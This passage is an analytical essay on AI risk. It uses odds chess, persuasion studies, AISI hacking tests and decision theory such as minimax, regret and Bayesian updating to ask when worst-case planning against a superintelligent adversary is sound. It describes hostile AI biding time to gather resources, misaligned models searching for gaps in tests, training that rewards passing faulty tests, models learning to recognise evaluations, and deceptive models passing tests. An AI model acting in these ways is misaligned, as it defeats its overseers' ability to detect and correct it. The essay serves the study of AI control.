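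The Leela Chess Zero project has since built engines for odds games, and they do far better. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes games played at a much slower pace, and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports a public contest that ended in March 2026.

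| Leela's handicap | Human opponent | Time for each human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet, the fastest kind of game | Match drawn |
| Queen, in return for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Xiong won 20–14 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Club players and masters, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
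| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | Leela won 14–2 |

Xiong, whose official blitz rating is over 2700, won a $300 prize as the first titled player to outscore the engine over 30 games in a row. Several other grandmasters tried and failed. Xiong had a losing record on his first day. He said that earlier practice against the queen-odds engine had helped him.

How much an extra queen helps a human depends on the chess engine. In 2023, a player rated 1100 with a queen's advantage beat Stockfish 14 nine times out of ten. By December 2025, Leela Chess Zero reported that a human needed to be close to International Master strength, a rating of roughly 2400, just to break even with its queen-odds engine in blitz. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the pace of play may have differed, but a gap of some 1,300 points is too large for the clock alone to explain. The 2023 result measured how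 much advantage a person needs against Stockfish 14, and it did not hold for an engine that looks for human mistakes, even though the board and rules were the same.

Some of the improvement came without a new model. The rook-odds engine in Jerusalem used a year-old neural network, but the developers had improved the search that selects which moves the network examines. A tolerable gap can therefore shrink when someone finds a better way to run the same network.

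Extra time to think also helped the humans a lot. At rook odds, Leela performed at a rating of 2909 in blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, but at only 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Leela still played at blitz speed in Jerusalem, on up to 12 boards at once, so nearly all the extra time went to the humans. The project estimates from these games that a fair match at the slow pace needs a human rated about 2400 for rook odds and about 2600 for knight odds. Those figures are as close as anyone has come to giving a value for g* in a contest between people and a superhuman machine.

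Even with an extra rook, players had little room for error. Nobody in Jerusalem won at rook odds with a Stockfish-measured accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90% to 92%.

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to break through, so Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. Beginners can see this, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White. The essay argues that an AI can be worse than a beginner at some things and still beat everybody, so people who find a silly mistake in a powerful system should not conclude that they are safe from it. The same position is also encouraging for defenders. Chess players call it a fortress, and even the strongest possible player could not win it with White, because no legal sequence of moves gets through unless Black opens the way.

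### A contest without a fixed board

Chess is a poor model of a conflict with an AI in several ways, as critics of the 2023 experiment immediately pointed out. Both players see the whole board, and neither can invent a new piece, recruit an ally or persuade an opposing piece to switch sides. The players also take turns, so a machine that thinks a million times faster still has to wait for its opponent to move, whereas outside chess it could act many times between human decisions.

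The objection I find hardest to answer on the amateur's behalf concerns the starting position.

In odds chess, the engine is made to start playing immediately without its queen. An AI with hostile aims and few resources would have better options than an open attack. It could cooperate, make itself useful and gather resources until its position improved, a plan that a person in its place would think of too. Odds games measure how well a stronger player fights from a bad position, but a stronger player in the real world would try to avoid fighting from one.

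Unlike in chess, defenders in the real world can also find new moves. During the Second World War, Germany forged British banknotes on a large scale. Even if forgeries were perfect, a government could issue a new note that is harder to copy and use bank and tax records to work out what people had before. Defenders who discover an AI's attack early also start with an advantage far greater than an extra queen in chess, since an AI running on known servers cannot easily use its intelligence to survive a missile strike or a power cut. Both kinds of response depend on defenders discovering the attack.

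The chess results show that resources can make up for a lack of skill, and that the amount needed to offset a given gap in skill depends on the opponent's training and on the time available. They do not show how much would be needed in biology, politics or war.

### Limits on prediction, physics and time

Some tasks are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, which leaves a superintelligence nothing to add. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, consider tasks that are too hard for anyone to do well. Their main example is predicting a *chaotic* system, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. If an initial error δ doubles every τ days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, the forecast lasts for

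T = τ · log₂(Δ/δ)

If the error in a forecast doubles daily and starts at a thousandth of the level that would make the forecast useless, the forecast lasts about ten days. Instruments a thousand times more precise extend it to 20 days, and instruments a million times more precise to 30. Heninger and Johnson note that weather simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days. No forecaster can remove the error completely, because quantum mechanics sets a minimum uncertainty at the scale of atoms, which chaos can amplify surprisingly fast.

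One suggestion is that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable even to a superintelligence, which would make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but how much this affects the brain as a whole is an open question.

Commenters replied that an agent can often get what it wants without long forecasts. People protect themselves from the weather by building roofs. A good pinball player cannot predict the ball for long, but keeps it where the flippers can control it. Chaotic systems can even be easy to steer, because a tiny push at the right moment has large effects later.

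To steer a chaotic system with small pushes, an agent must keep observing the system and adjusting its pushes. If it loses contact, its influence soon becomes unpredictable. One commenter remarked that a retreat in the countryside might be enough to clear a person's mind of a manipulator's work. Defenders who watch the system and correct it can also cancel many small pushes. Chaos is therefore a good reason to limit how often an AI can observe and act, but it gives little reason to expect the AI to fail without those limits.

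Missing information limits what an adversary can deduce, even where chaos plays no part. However intelligent the adversary is, it cannot deduce the result of a coin toss it has no evidence about, and it may be unable to work out where a particular submarine is. But it could ask someone, bribe someone or break into the computer where the answer is stored, so the defender still has to guard every copy of the secret.

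Even Yudkowsky accepts physical law as a limit for fallback measures. In practice, though, the best-established laws rule out feats that an adversary rarely needs. An AI cannot send a signal faster than light, but a signal travelling at the speed of light can circle the Earth in less than a seventh of a second.

Experiments take time, and faster thinking doesn't always shorten them. If a project needs four years of thought and six years of waiting for results, a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster will finish in slightly more than six years instead of ten. A better researcher could reduce the six years by choosing more informative experiments, running many at once, or finding a plan that needs no slow experiments. An attacker can test a software attack on a copy of the program in seconds, so the need to wait for results gives much less protection against software attacks than against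 a new disease.

### Other capable defenders

People who argue from superior intelligence usually picture one AI against unaided humanity. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, published on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that the harm a hostile agent can do depends on its relative power, so there is no absolute level of intelligence at which its existence means doom. With its estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today other states keep it in check.

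Barak treats intelligence, to a first approximation, as something people get from computing power. Attackers use some to cause harm, and defenders use some to prevent it. If AI makes both sides more effective by the same factor, the balance between them does not change, but the factors may differ. Suppose defenders have 100 times as much computing power as attackers, and AI makes attackers ten times as effective but defenders only twice as effective. The defenders' advantage then falls to 20 to 1, which may or may not be enough.

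Barak accepts that the safe ratio could change but expects the change to be limited. He also thinks the difficulty of an attack grows faster than its size, since killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. A reader replied that the number of people a single malicious person can kill seems to have risen throughout history as technology has improved, and that superintelligence would speed this up.

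Barak's argument has two conditions. The first is that humanity does not face a single superintelligence that wants to destroy everyone, which he agrees would doom it. The second is that the defenders' AI systems are on the defenders' side. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, July 2026), he relies on the observation that current models tend to fail in ways related to their assigned task and do not seem to pursue secret aims. This makes it unlikely that a model and the model monitoring it would collude, though he says that more capable models might still begin to scheme. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that a balance between superintelligences has to hold the first time.

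In the later essay, Barak also concedes part of the case for rich domains. Standard game theory assumes that both players know all the available moves, but he writes that a much more intelligent player could have strategies its opponent doesn't know about. It could also predict the opponent's strategy, apart from any random choices. He proposes making sure that defenders have much more computing power and use it well, which he thinks would shift many contests in their favour.

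He expects the result to vary by field. In computer security, he thinks AI will eventually help defenders more, because it makes bugs cheaper to fix and could give even a small charity a round-the-clock security team. Attackers may adopt it sooner, so defenders could be worse off in the short run. He is less sure about biological weapons, where defence also requires vaccines, protective equipment and early detection of outbreaks.

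### Persuasion

Persuasion is a good test of whether being smarter means winning, because an AI that could talk anyone into anything would need few other abilities. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI.

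The AI systems moved opinion further than every group of humans. They beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and elite debaters by 4.6, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

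Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. The AI answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at the debaters' length and pace, its advantage over specially coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Slowing it down also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, and their accuracy mattered less.

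A simple limit on resources therefore removed the AI's entire measured advantage over the best humans. The AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion, so the limit did not make it harmless. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

To persuade people, an AI must also get them to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, while the other two used an ordinary chatbot. One of those two groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by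 the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly finds no evidence that the persuasive power measured in studies has carried over to the real world. These findings are more reassuring about voters, who can change the subject, than about an AI's operators, whose job may require them to read its arguments at length, as the people in the open conversation did.

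### Network security

In network security, newer models have succeeded where an earlier one failed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried three OpenAI models on its hardest simulated network, with the models' safeguards against hacking switched off. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two models in the title broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

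A test against GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have shown the network withstanding every attack, but the next models succeeded against it, although nobody had weakened it in between. A better model made the difference between failure and success here, gained a few points over expert debaters in persuasion, and would gain nothing against a fortress in chess. A defender relying on a measured limit has to measure it in the domain where the safeguard will operate, and again when the adversary changes.

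## When planning for the worst case is sound

Nobody can measure the limits of an AI system that doesn't exist yet, so designers often plan for the worst. *Worst-case reasoning* judges a plan by its result under the most harmful conditions that the assumptions allow. People have several reasons for planning this way, and an objection that refutes one may not apply to another.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

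The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, distinguished five main reasons and argued that people often confuse them.

One condition that makes planning for the worst case sound is that something is optimising against the defender. If ten clever people check the actions proposed by a misaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with its makers'), Shlegeris expects the AI to find a harmful action that they miss. Only a tiny share of the possible actions are disastrous, but that doesn't protect the defender, just as the rarity of harmful inputs didn't protect Coral's one-kilobyte system.

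Planning for the worst case is also sound when most of the possibilities are bad. If nine in ten mushrooms in a wood are poisonous, someone who eats one at random will probably be poisoned, even though nobody planted them as a trap. Some researchers similarly argue that training can go wrong in more ways than it can go right, so it will probably produce an AI that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

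People may also plan for the worst case because they want a solution that works in general. A cryptographer may assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though she doesn't think this usually happens. Either she finds a method that also works in every easier situation, or she learns that people must keep the eavesdropper off the line some other way.

A researcher may concentrate on bad scenarios because extra effort makes the most difference there. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely can still work on problems that matter only if things turn out harder than expected.

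Finally, many small risks can add up. Shlegeris doesn't think it very likely that a terrorist will join an AI's data labelers and poison its training data, but he guesses that there are 100 scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 63%. Preventing them one by one is therefore worth some people's time, although the security researcher Cormac Herley has warned that lists of precautions built this way tend only to grow.

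Mary Phuong suggested to Shlegeris that some of these reasons are predictions that things will go badly, while others are choices about where to work. The predictions include the claims that something is optimising against the defender and that most possibilities are bad, and evidence can count against them. Even an optimist can choose to look for a general solution or to work where effort matters most. The case of many small risks involves both, since the 63% is a prediction and tackling each unlikely scenario is a choice.

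The difference matters when somebody objects that a scenario is far-fetched. The cryptographer can agree and still keep the worst-case assumption. Someone who thinks most possibilities are bad has to disagree and argue that bad ones are common. Someone who fears a hostile AI can agree that the action is strange, but reply that the AI is using a powerful search to look for actions like it. A researcher who adopts a pessimistic assumption as a working tool should be careful not to cite it later as a forecast.

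### Searching for a gap and stumbling into one

Shlegeris wrote his essay after noticing that he had confused two of these reasons while thinking about tests meant to catch a misaligned AI during training.

Suppose 100 strategies would get an AI past a test, and the developers block 99 of them. If the AI searches well, it will probably find the last one, so the developers have gained very little.

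Suppose instead that training is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 AI systems, and that 100 of these are misaligned and would pass the test. If the developers reduce that number to one, the chance of getting such a system falls from 10% to 0.1%. They have removed 99% of the problem in both cases, but this makes them much safer only in the second.

If a misaligned AI already exists, it can search for gaps in the developers' test, so they need to know whether the test has any gap at all. Training adjusts the numbers in a neural network to improve the network's score, not to produce a misaligned AI, and a dangerous system that training never produces can't search for gaps. To judge whether training will produce a misaligned AI that passes the test, the developers need to know how common such systems are.

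Training doesn't select an AI's motives at random, and it can favor motives the developers don't want. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, point out that if an AI can get a higher score by disobeying instructions, training selects against wanting to follow them. For example, a programming exercise may include a faulty test that only a wrong program can pass. An AI that cares about passing tests will then outscore one that cares about writing what the user wanted.

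Developers can also make a good test unreliable by training on its results. Suppose 20% of the training methods they might try produce a well-behaved AI, and the test passes 95% of well-behaved systems and 5% of the others. If they discard every system that fails and start again with an unrelated method, a system that passes has an 83% chance of being well behaved. If they instead keep training each system until it passes, the badly behaved ones may learn to recognise the test, in which case the chance falls back to 20%. Mallen and Shlegeris think something like this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which became better at noticing when people were evaluating it.

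### Minimax and expected loss

The classic rule for worst-case decisions comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who proposed it in 1939. It is called *minimax* because it minimises the maximum loss. If L(d, a) is the loss from choosing option d when the situation turns out to be a, the rule is to choose the d that achieves

min over d of [ max over a of L(d, a) ]

When people count gains instead of losses, they call the same idea *maximin*. According to *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), Wald wrote that we can hardly say Nature wants to maximise our risk, but that it may be reasonable to behave "as if" it did, since we don't know what it will choose.

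The main alternative is to minimise *expected loss*, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Unlike minimax, this requires probabilities. But ignoring probabilities can lead to strange choices when people know them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example in which one option yields 7 or 6, depending on the situation, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. If the first situation has a probability of 99%, the second option yields 14.9 on average and the first only 6.99.

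Whether a safeguard is the minimax choice can depend entirely on the adversary model. Suppose a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, and a designer can choose no defence, a weak one that adds a loss of 1, or a strong one that adds a loss of 10. The strong defence stops every adversary up to a stated level of ability, and the weak one stops some of these but not the most capable.

| Option | Worst case if the adversary stays within the stated level | Worst case if the adversary has no limits |
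|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Weak defence | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| Strong defence | 10 | 1,010 |

Minimax selects the strong defence when the adversary is bounded. If someone removes the bound to be more careful, every defence fails in the worst case, so minimax selects the cheapest option, which is no defence.

Expected loss doesn't have this problem, because a defence gets credit for the adversaries it does stop. Suppose the weak defence would stop 30% of attacks and the strong one 60%:

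| Chance of an attack | Expected loss with no defence | With the weak defence | With the strong defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 71 | 50 |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.7 | 10.4 |

The best choice changes from the strong defence to the weak one, and then to no defence, as attacks become less likely. In this example, the strong defence is still worthwhile at a 10% chance of attack, even though it fails four times in ten. However, nobody has good figures for the chance that a future AI will attack, or for the share of its attacks that a given defence would stop.

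The statistician Leonard Savage criticised Wald's version of minimax as ultra-pessimistic. He pointed out that in some problems no amount of experimentation would change its recommendation. That is true of the unlimited adversary here, because a thousand successful trials of the strong defence would still leave the defence's worst case at 1,010.

Savage preferred to apply the rule to *regret*, the difference between the loss someone suffers and the smallest loss any option would have given in the same situation. Suppose the adversary might be within the stated level or beyond it. If it is within the level, the loss with no defence is 990 greater than with the strong defence. If it is beyond the level, the loss with the strong defence is 10 greater than with none. The largest possible regrets are 990 for no defence, 991 for the weak one and 10 for the strong one, so the rule now selects the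 strong defence. This holds only while the adversary might be one that the strong defence can stop.

Giocoli explains that Savage saw this as a compromise for groups whose members disagree about probabilities. If one adviser is sure that the strong defence will work and another is sure that it will fail, choosing it adds only 10 to the loss the pessimist expects, while choosing nothing adds 990 to the loss the optimist expects. Many disputes about AI seem to fit this description. But Savage lost faith in minimax as a general foundation for statistics, and by 1961 he was calling that project an acknowledged failure.

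Philosophers disagree about which version of the rule is the cautious one. In an example by Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying, and people can add iron acetate, which may save it but will harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to animals as a loss of 5, the worst result of treatment is a loss of 17, because the lake may die anyway. Under maximin, people should therefore leave the lake alone, which Hansson defends as the precautionary choice. Under minimax regret, they should treat it, since the largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without. For a defender facing an adversary that might be unstoppable, Hansson's reading would mean rejecting a measure that might prevent the catastrophe and would do little harm by comparison.

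### Objections from security practice

Some of the sharpest criticism of worst-case reasoning comes from security professionals. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, Schneier (2010) recalls a security conference where a moderator asked a panel of experts for their nightmare scenarios. He answered that his was "that people keep talking about their nightmare scenarios."

Schneier objects that worst-case thinking covers only half of the costs and benefits, and that it wrongly requires anyone who proposes an action to prove that the nightmare is impossible. He says it also rewards ignorance, because people fill gaps in their knowledge with whatever they can imagine. He adds that it can support either side of an argument, since a nuclear power plant could melt down, but a country without it could run short of power and fall into anarchy.

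In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) makes a similar objection to strong rules that require regulating an activity even when nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. He considers such rules paralysing because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk.

These objections are strongest against people who treat a possibility as a prediction. They are weaker against cryptographers, who ask for a proof that no attack in a certain class will succeed. That request is reasonable because the class has limits, so a designer can sometimes meet it. Schneier objects to imagining the worst outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He does not object to imagining attacks, since the security mindset that Coral recommends takes its name from him.

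In *This World of Ours*, Mickens (2014) made fun of the adversaries in security papers, describing them as villains with "fantastic (yet oddly constrained) powers". Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, proposed that your opponent is either Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, or not Mossad. He wrote that a good password and some common sense about suspicious emails will probably protect you from anyone who isn't Mossad. If your opponent is Mossad, he joked, you will die whatever you do, though he suggested trying magical amulets, or faking your own death and moving into a submarine.

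The joke has the same structure as the example with three defences. It assumes that every opponent is either so weak that a cheap defence stops it or so strong that nothing does, in which case nobody should pay for a strong defence. But plenty of opponents are in between. Schneier (2015) reposted the passage in *Mickens on Security*, where one reader replied that intelligence staff could sell their methods to criminals, which would blur the boundary. Another said that encryption was meant to make mass surveillance so expensive that agencies could watch only selected targets, and was never meant to save those targets.

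The odd constraints that Mickens mocks make this defence possible. Suppose an agency has $10 million to spend on reading people's messages. It can read ten million people's messages at $1 a person, but only a thousand people's at $10,000. Encryption that raises the price this much protects nearly everybody, even if the agency can still break into any one device it chooses.

### Harm that nobody can undo

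Schneier's objections do not rule out extra caution about irreversible harm, and governments have accepted such caution in environmental law. The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration holds that when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against them. Because the measures must be cost-effective, this principle still considers both the costs and the benefits in Schneier's calculation.

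Irreversibility matters because it removes the chance to learn from a mistake. Suppose a company can launch a system that has a 90% chance of gaining 150 units of money and a 10% chance of losing 1,000. Launching now is worth 35 on average. If the company can instead spend a year and 20 units finding out whether the system is safe, and launch only if it is, the average rises to 115. But if the company could repair a failure, so that it lost only 50, launching at once would be worth 130 on average, which is more than testing first. None of these calculations assumes the worst case, but testing first is the better choice only when a failure would be too costly to repair afterwards.

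Yudkowsky makes the same distinction in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to his dialogue between Coral and Amber. Coral says that if a program destroys nothing important when it fails, its makers should probably plan to fix bugs as they appear. She expects a secure version of a novel project, designed against an adversary from the start, to take at least two more years or 50% more time, whichever is less. She also says that OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, can't do a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does.

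Amber has invested in a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr. Topaz, isn't interested in how someone might trick the drones into handing over money. Amber asks Coral to give him a few tips, hoping to raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%.

Coral replies that chances of success often follow a *logistic curve*, on which effort multiplies the odds instead of adding percentage points. If x measures how much better the project's security work is than the problem requires, then

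P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Coral guesses that the odds against Mr. Topaz are a million to one. If her tips made his odds five times better, they would still be 200,000 to one against, and both chances round to 0.0%. The same fivefold improvement in odds would raise a project's chance of success from 15% to 47%.

The slope of the curve is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success. It is largest when P is 50%, where a little extra work raises the chance of success about 25 times as much as it does at 1% or 99%. Shlegeris uses this to argue that researchers who think the chance of disaster is below 50% should work on scenarios worse than they expect, while those who think it is higher should work on better ones. The curve therefore doesn't support always planning for the worst case. It also leaves out how many people are already working on each scenario, which could change where extra work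 is most useful.

This partly answers anyone who defends a weak safeguard because it must be better than nothing. A safeguard that improves hopeless odds may take effort that would achieve far more elsewhere. But this answer depends on the starting odds, and Coral's million to one is a guess about a man she hasn't met. Even tiny improvements can matter when the stakes are enormous. If eight billion lives depended on Mr. Topaz, Coral's tips would save an average of about 32,000. They would still be a poor use of her time if she could help the project with a 15% chance instead.

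### Conditions for sound use

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, proposed limiting maximin to cases where people have no reliable probabilities and care little about gains above the minimum the rule guarantees. The options it rejects must also have unacceptable outcomes, and every outcome considered must be realistic. Hopster reports that the philosopher Henry Shue calls a similar condition an "anti-paranoia requirement", since nobody should take precautions against every catastrophe someone can imagine. Buying home insurance fits Gardiner's conditions well, because the homeowner pays a little each year to avoid a loss from fire that he couldn't bear.

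Worst-case planning against an adversary is sound under somewhat different conditions, because an adversary can make an unlikely outcome happen on purpose. The most basic condition is that something really does select for ways to defeat the safeguard, such as a burglar, a hostile AI, or a training process that rewards cheating. A control proposal assumes that this condition holds. For accidents, the designer should instead estimate how often they will happen.

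Planning for the worst case also requires an adversary that can keep searching for a gap without consequences. Suppose each attempt on a safeguard has a 1% chance of success. An adversary that can try 500 times without consequences has a 99% chance of getting through. If the defenders of the same safeguard notice half of the failed attempts and shut the adversary out as soon as they notice one, its chance falls to about 2%. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of a program can fail without consequences, so the defender should assume that the attacker will find any gap that exists. An AI that can test its ideas only on the live system, while its operators watch, may be closer to the second case.

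Planning for the worst case is sound only when the defenders couldn't recover from the loss. Banks accept some fraud because they can refund the customer and change the rules, whereas trying to stop every possible fraud would force them to refuse many honest payments. But designers have good reason to give up ordinary benefits to avoid a failure that nobody would survive.

Finally, at least one option must do better than the others in the worst case. None of the three defences did against an adversary with no limits. A fourth option is not to build the system and to give up its benefits. If those benefits are worth 200, not building has a worst-case loss of 200 against any adversary, so minimax selects it over all three defences when the adversary has no limits. Against the bounded adversary, building with the strong defence is still better, with a worst-case loss of 10. The choice between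 building with strong safeguards and not building can therefore depend on whether anyone can justify the assumed limit on the adversary.

If a less careful rival might build the system anyway, the worst case of holding back is 1,200 rather than 200, because the company loses the benefits and the catastrophe still happens. Minimax would then again favour building with no defence. To avoid this, the analyst has to state and justify limits on what both the rival and the AI can do.

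## When a worst-case claim can no longer be tested

If an analyst states the limits on an adversary, other people can find out if those limits are wrong. A claim that leaves them out can be much harder to check. A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would contradict it. "This safe will resist a drill for 30 minutes" is falsifiable, because a tester might drill it open in 20. "Somebody will open this safe one day" is not, because however long the safe stays shut, somebody could still open it later.

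In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) argues that much ordinary security advice is as hard to refute as the claim about "one day". He doesn't discuss AI, but his argument applies almost unchanged to claims about superintelligence.

### What an attack can refute

If thieves empty a bank account by guessing its password, the owner knows that the password wasn't good enough. If nobody has emptied it, the password may be good, or the thieves may not have tried yet. People can never observe that a system is secure, because security is partly about the future.

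Herley's example is a claim that somebody will guess a certain six-character password. A successful guess would confirm the claim, but no number of years without one could refute it unless the claim came with a deadline. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. There are only about 309 million such passwords, and his would be insecure by standard advice. His fifteen years don't refute that advice, since someone might still guess the password.

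Suppose somebody recommends a protective measure X. They might mean that X is *sufficient*, so that everything with X is secure, or that X is *necessary*, so that everything without X is insecure. Take passwords of more than 40 random characters:

| Claim | What would refute it | Could anyone observe this? |
|---|---|---|
| Such a password is sufficient | Somebody guesses one | Yes |
| Such a password is necessary | A shorter password that nobody will ever guess | No |

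These claims are easy to confuse because a break-in at an account with a short password seems to support both. Herley warns that people can therefore turn a claim that X is sufficient into a claim that X is necessary, and no evidence will expose the mistake.

A proof doesn't remove the difficulty, because it has to start from assumptions about what attackers can and cannot do. Suppose a designer assumes that attackers cannot factor a certain large number but can read the file of hashed passwords. If attackers can in fact factor the number, a successful attack will reveal the mistake. But nothing will reveal that they can't read the file, because the fact that nobody has stolen it yet doesn't show that nobody could.

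Claims about what attackers cannot do are falsifiable, unlike claims about what they can do. Ciphers depend on the falsifiable kind, which is why AI systems could overturn several hardness assumptions in the autumn of 2026. The argument about superintelligence depends mainly on the other kind, such as the claim that an attacker could find a strategy no human would think of.

### Measures that only accumulate

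The practical problem with Herley's asymmetry is that the list of precautions only gets longer. A new attack, or even an imagined one, gives people a reason to add a precaution. But if they believe the precaution is necessary, no observation can give them a reason to drop it.

A long list may also be impossible to follow. Using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a breach at one site from exposing the others, but to call it necessary is to require something people can't do. A person with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords would have to remember 4,525 random bits, including about 525 to match passwords to accounts. Herley compares this to memorising π to 1,362 places.

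People can't rank the list of precautions by importance either. If two precautions rest on different untestable assumptions, people can only ask which assumption sounds more plausible. Herley cites a survey in which 231 computer security experts differed greatly over which advice mattered most to ordinary users.

Precautions against a superintelligent AI can accumulate in the same way. Someone imagines that the AI could use its circuits as a radio, so its computer needs a metal cage. Someone else imagines that it could persuade its operators to do anything, so nobody may talk to it. No test on a present-day AI could show that either precaution is unnecessary, because a smarter AI might still defeat a system that lacks it. If enough precautions accumulate, no useful AI can satisfy them all. That would defeat a control proposal, but it wouldn't undermine the position of Yudkowsky and Soares,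 who don't think anybody should build a superintelligence yet.

### "A sufficiently intelligent AI"

Security advice often has the form "if these conditions hold and you don't do X, something bad will happen". Herley points out that the conditions may be too loosely defined to test, as in "a sufficiently motivated attacker". If an attack fails, a defender of the claim can always say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, compare such claims to "no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge", which nobody can refute while "true" is left undefined.

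"A sufficiently intelligent AI will get past this safeguard" is elastic in the same way. Using W(D, a) again for "defence D withstands adversary a", and treating ability as a single number for simplicity, the claim is

∃s ∀a: if ability(a) > s, then ¬W(D, a)

The claim is that every AI above some level of ability s defeats D. If an AI with an ability of 50 fails to defeat D, then s is at least 50. A failure by a more able AI only raises that minimum, so no series of failures can refute the claim.

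The claim is nevertheless false for some safeguards. Freivalds's check uses coin tosses to test a matrix product, and it accepts a wrong product at most half the time, however able the supplier is, provided the supplier cannot foresee or tamper with the tosses. People know this from a proof, and testing increasingly able suppliers would never have established it.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, but two newer models later succeeded. This supports the claim that a sufficiently intelligent model would break in. But people could have made the same claim if the newer models had failed, because they never had to specify how much intelligence is sufficient. A prediction that OpenAI's next model would break in on at least half its runs would have had a real chance of being wrong.

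Herley's solution is to state the conditions under which a measure should make an observable difference. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks, so a record of safe voyages can't show whether lifeboats are useful. Adding the condition "if the ship sinks" makes the claim that lifeboats work testable, because it would be false if passengers with lifeboats survived sinkings no more often than passengers without them.

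A defender of an AI safeguard could claim that a specific model, told to steal a file and given 500 attempts, will succeed less often with the safeguard than without it. If the results are the same, the safeguard is useless under those conditions. A pessimist could claim that any model above a stated score on a specific hacking test will steal the file within 500 attempts. A single model that scored higher and failed would refute this.

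This repair works only where someone can create the conditions. Nobody can yet test a safeguard on a superintelligence, and if one existed, the test might be too dangerous to run. A model may also behave differently in a test than it would when the consequences were real.

### A model that passes every test

Herley is concerned with strict refutation, but evidence can also make a claim less likely without refuting it. Bayes's rule shows by how much. Call a model *deceptive* if it has harmful aims and hides them, and suppose that people start by giving a new model a 10% chance of being deceptive. The odds are then 1 to 9. After a series of tests that the model passes,

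new odds = old odds × P(passes all | deceptive) / P(passes all | honest)

If honest and deceptive models both always pass, passing is no evidence of which kind a model is. A 10% chance of deception before testing is still exactly 10% after 100 or a million clean tests.

Now suppose that a deceptive model passes each test with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It passes all 100 with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. If the model does pass them all, the odds that it is deceptive fall from 1 in 9 to about 1 in 1,500, and the chance of deception falls to about 0.07%. Passing all 100 tests is therefore strong evidence against deception, even though each test catches a deceptive model only one time in twenty, provided the tests are independent.

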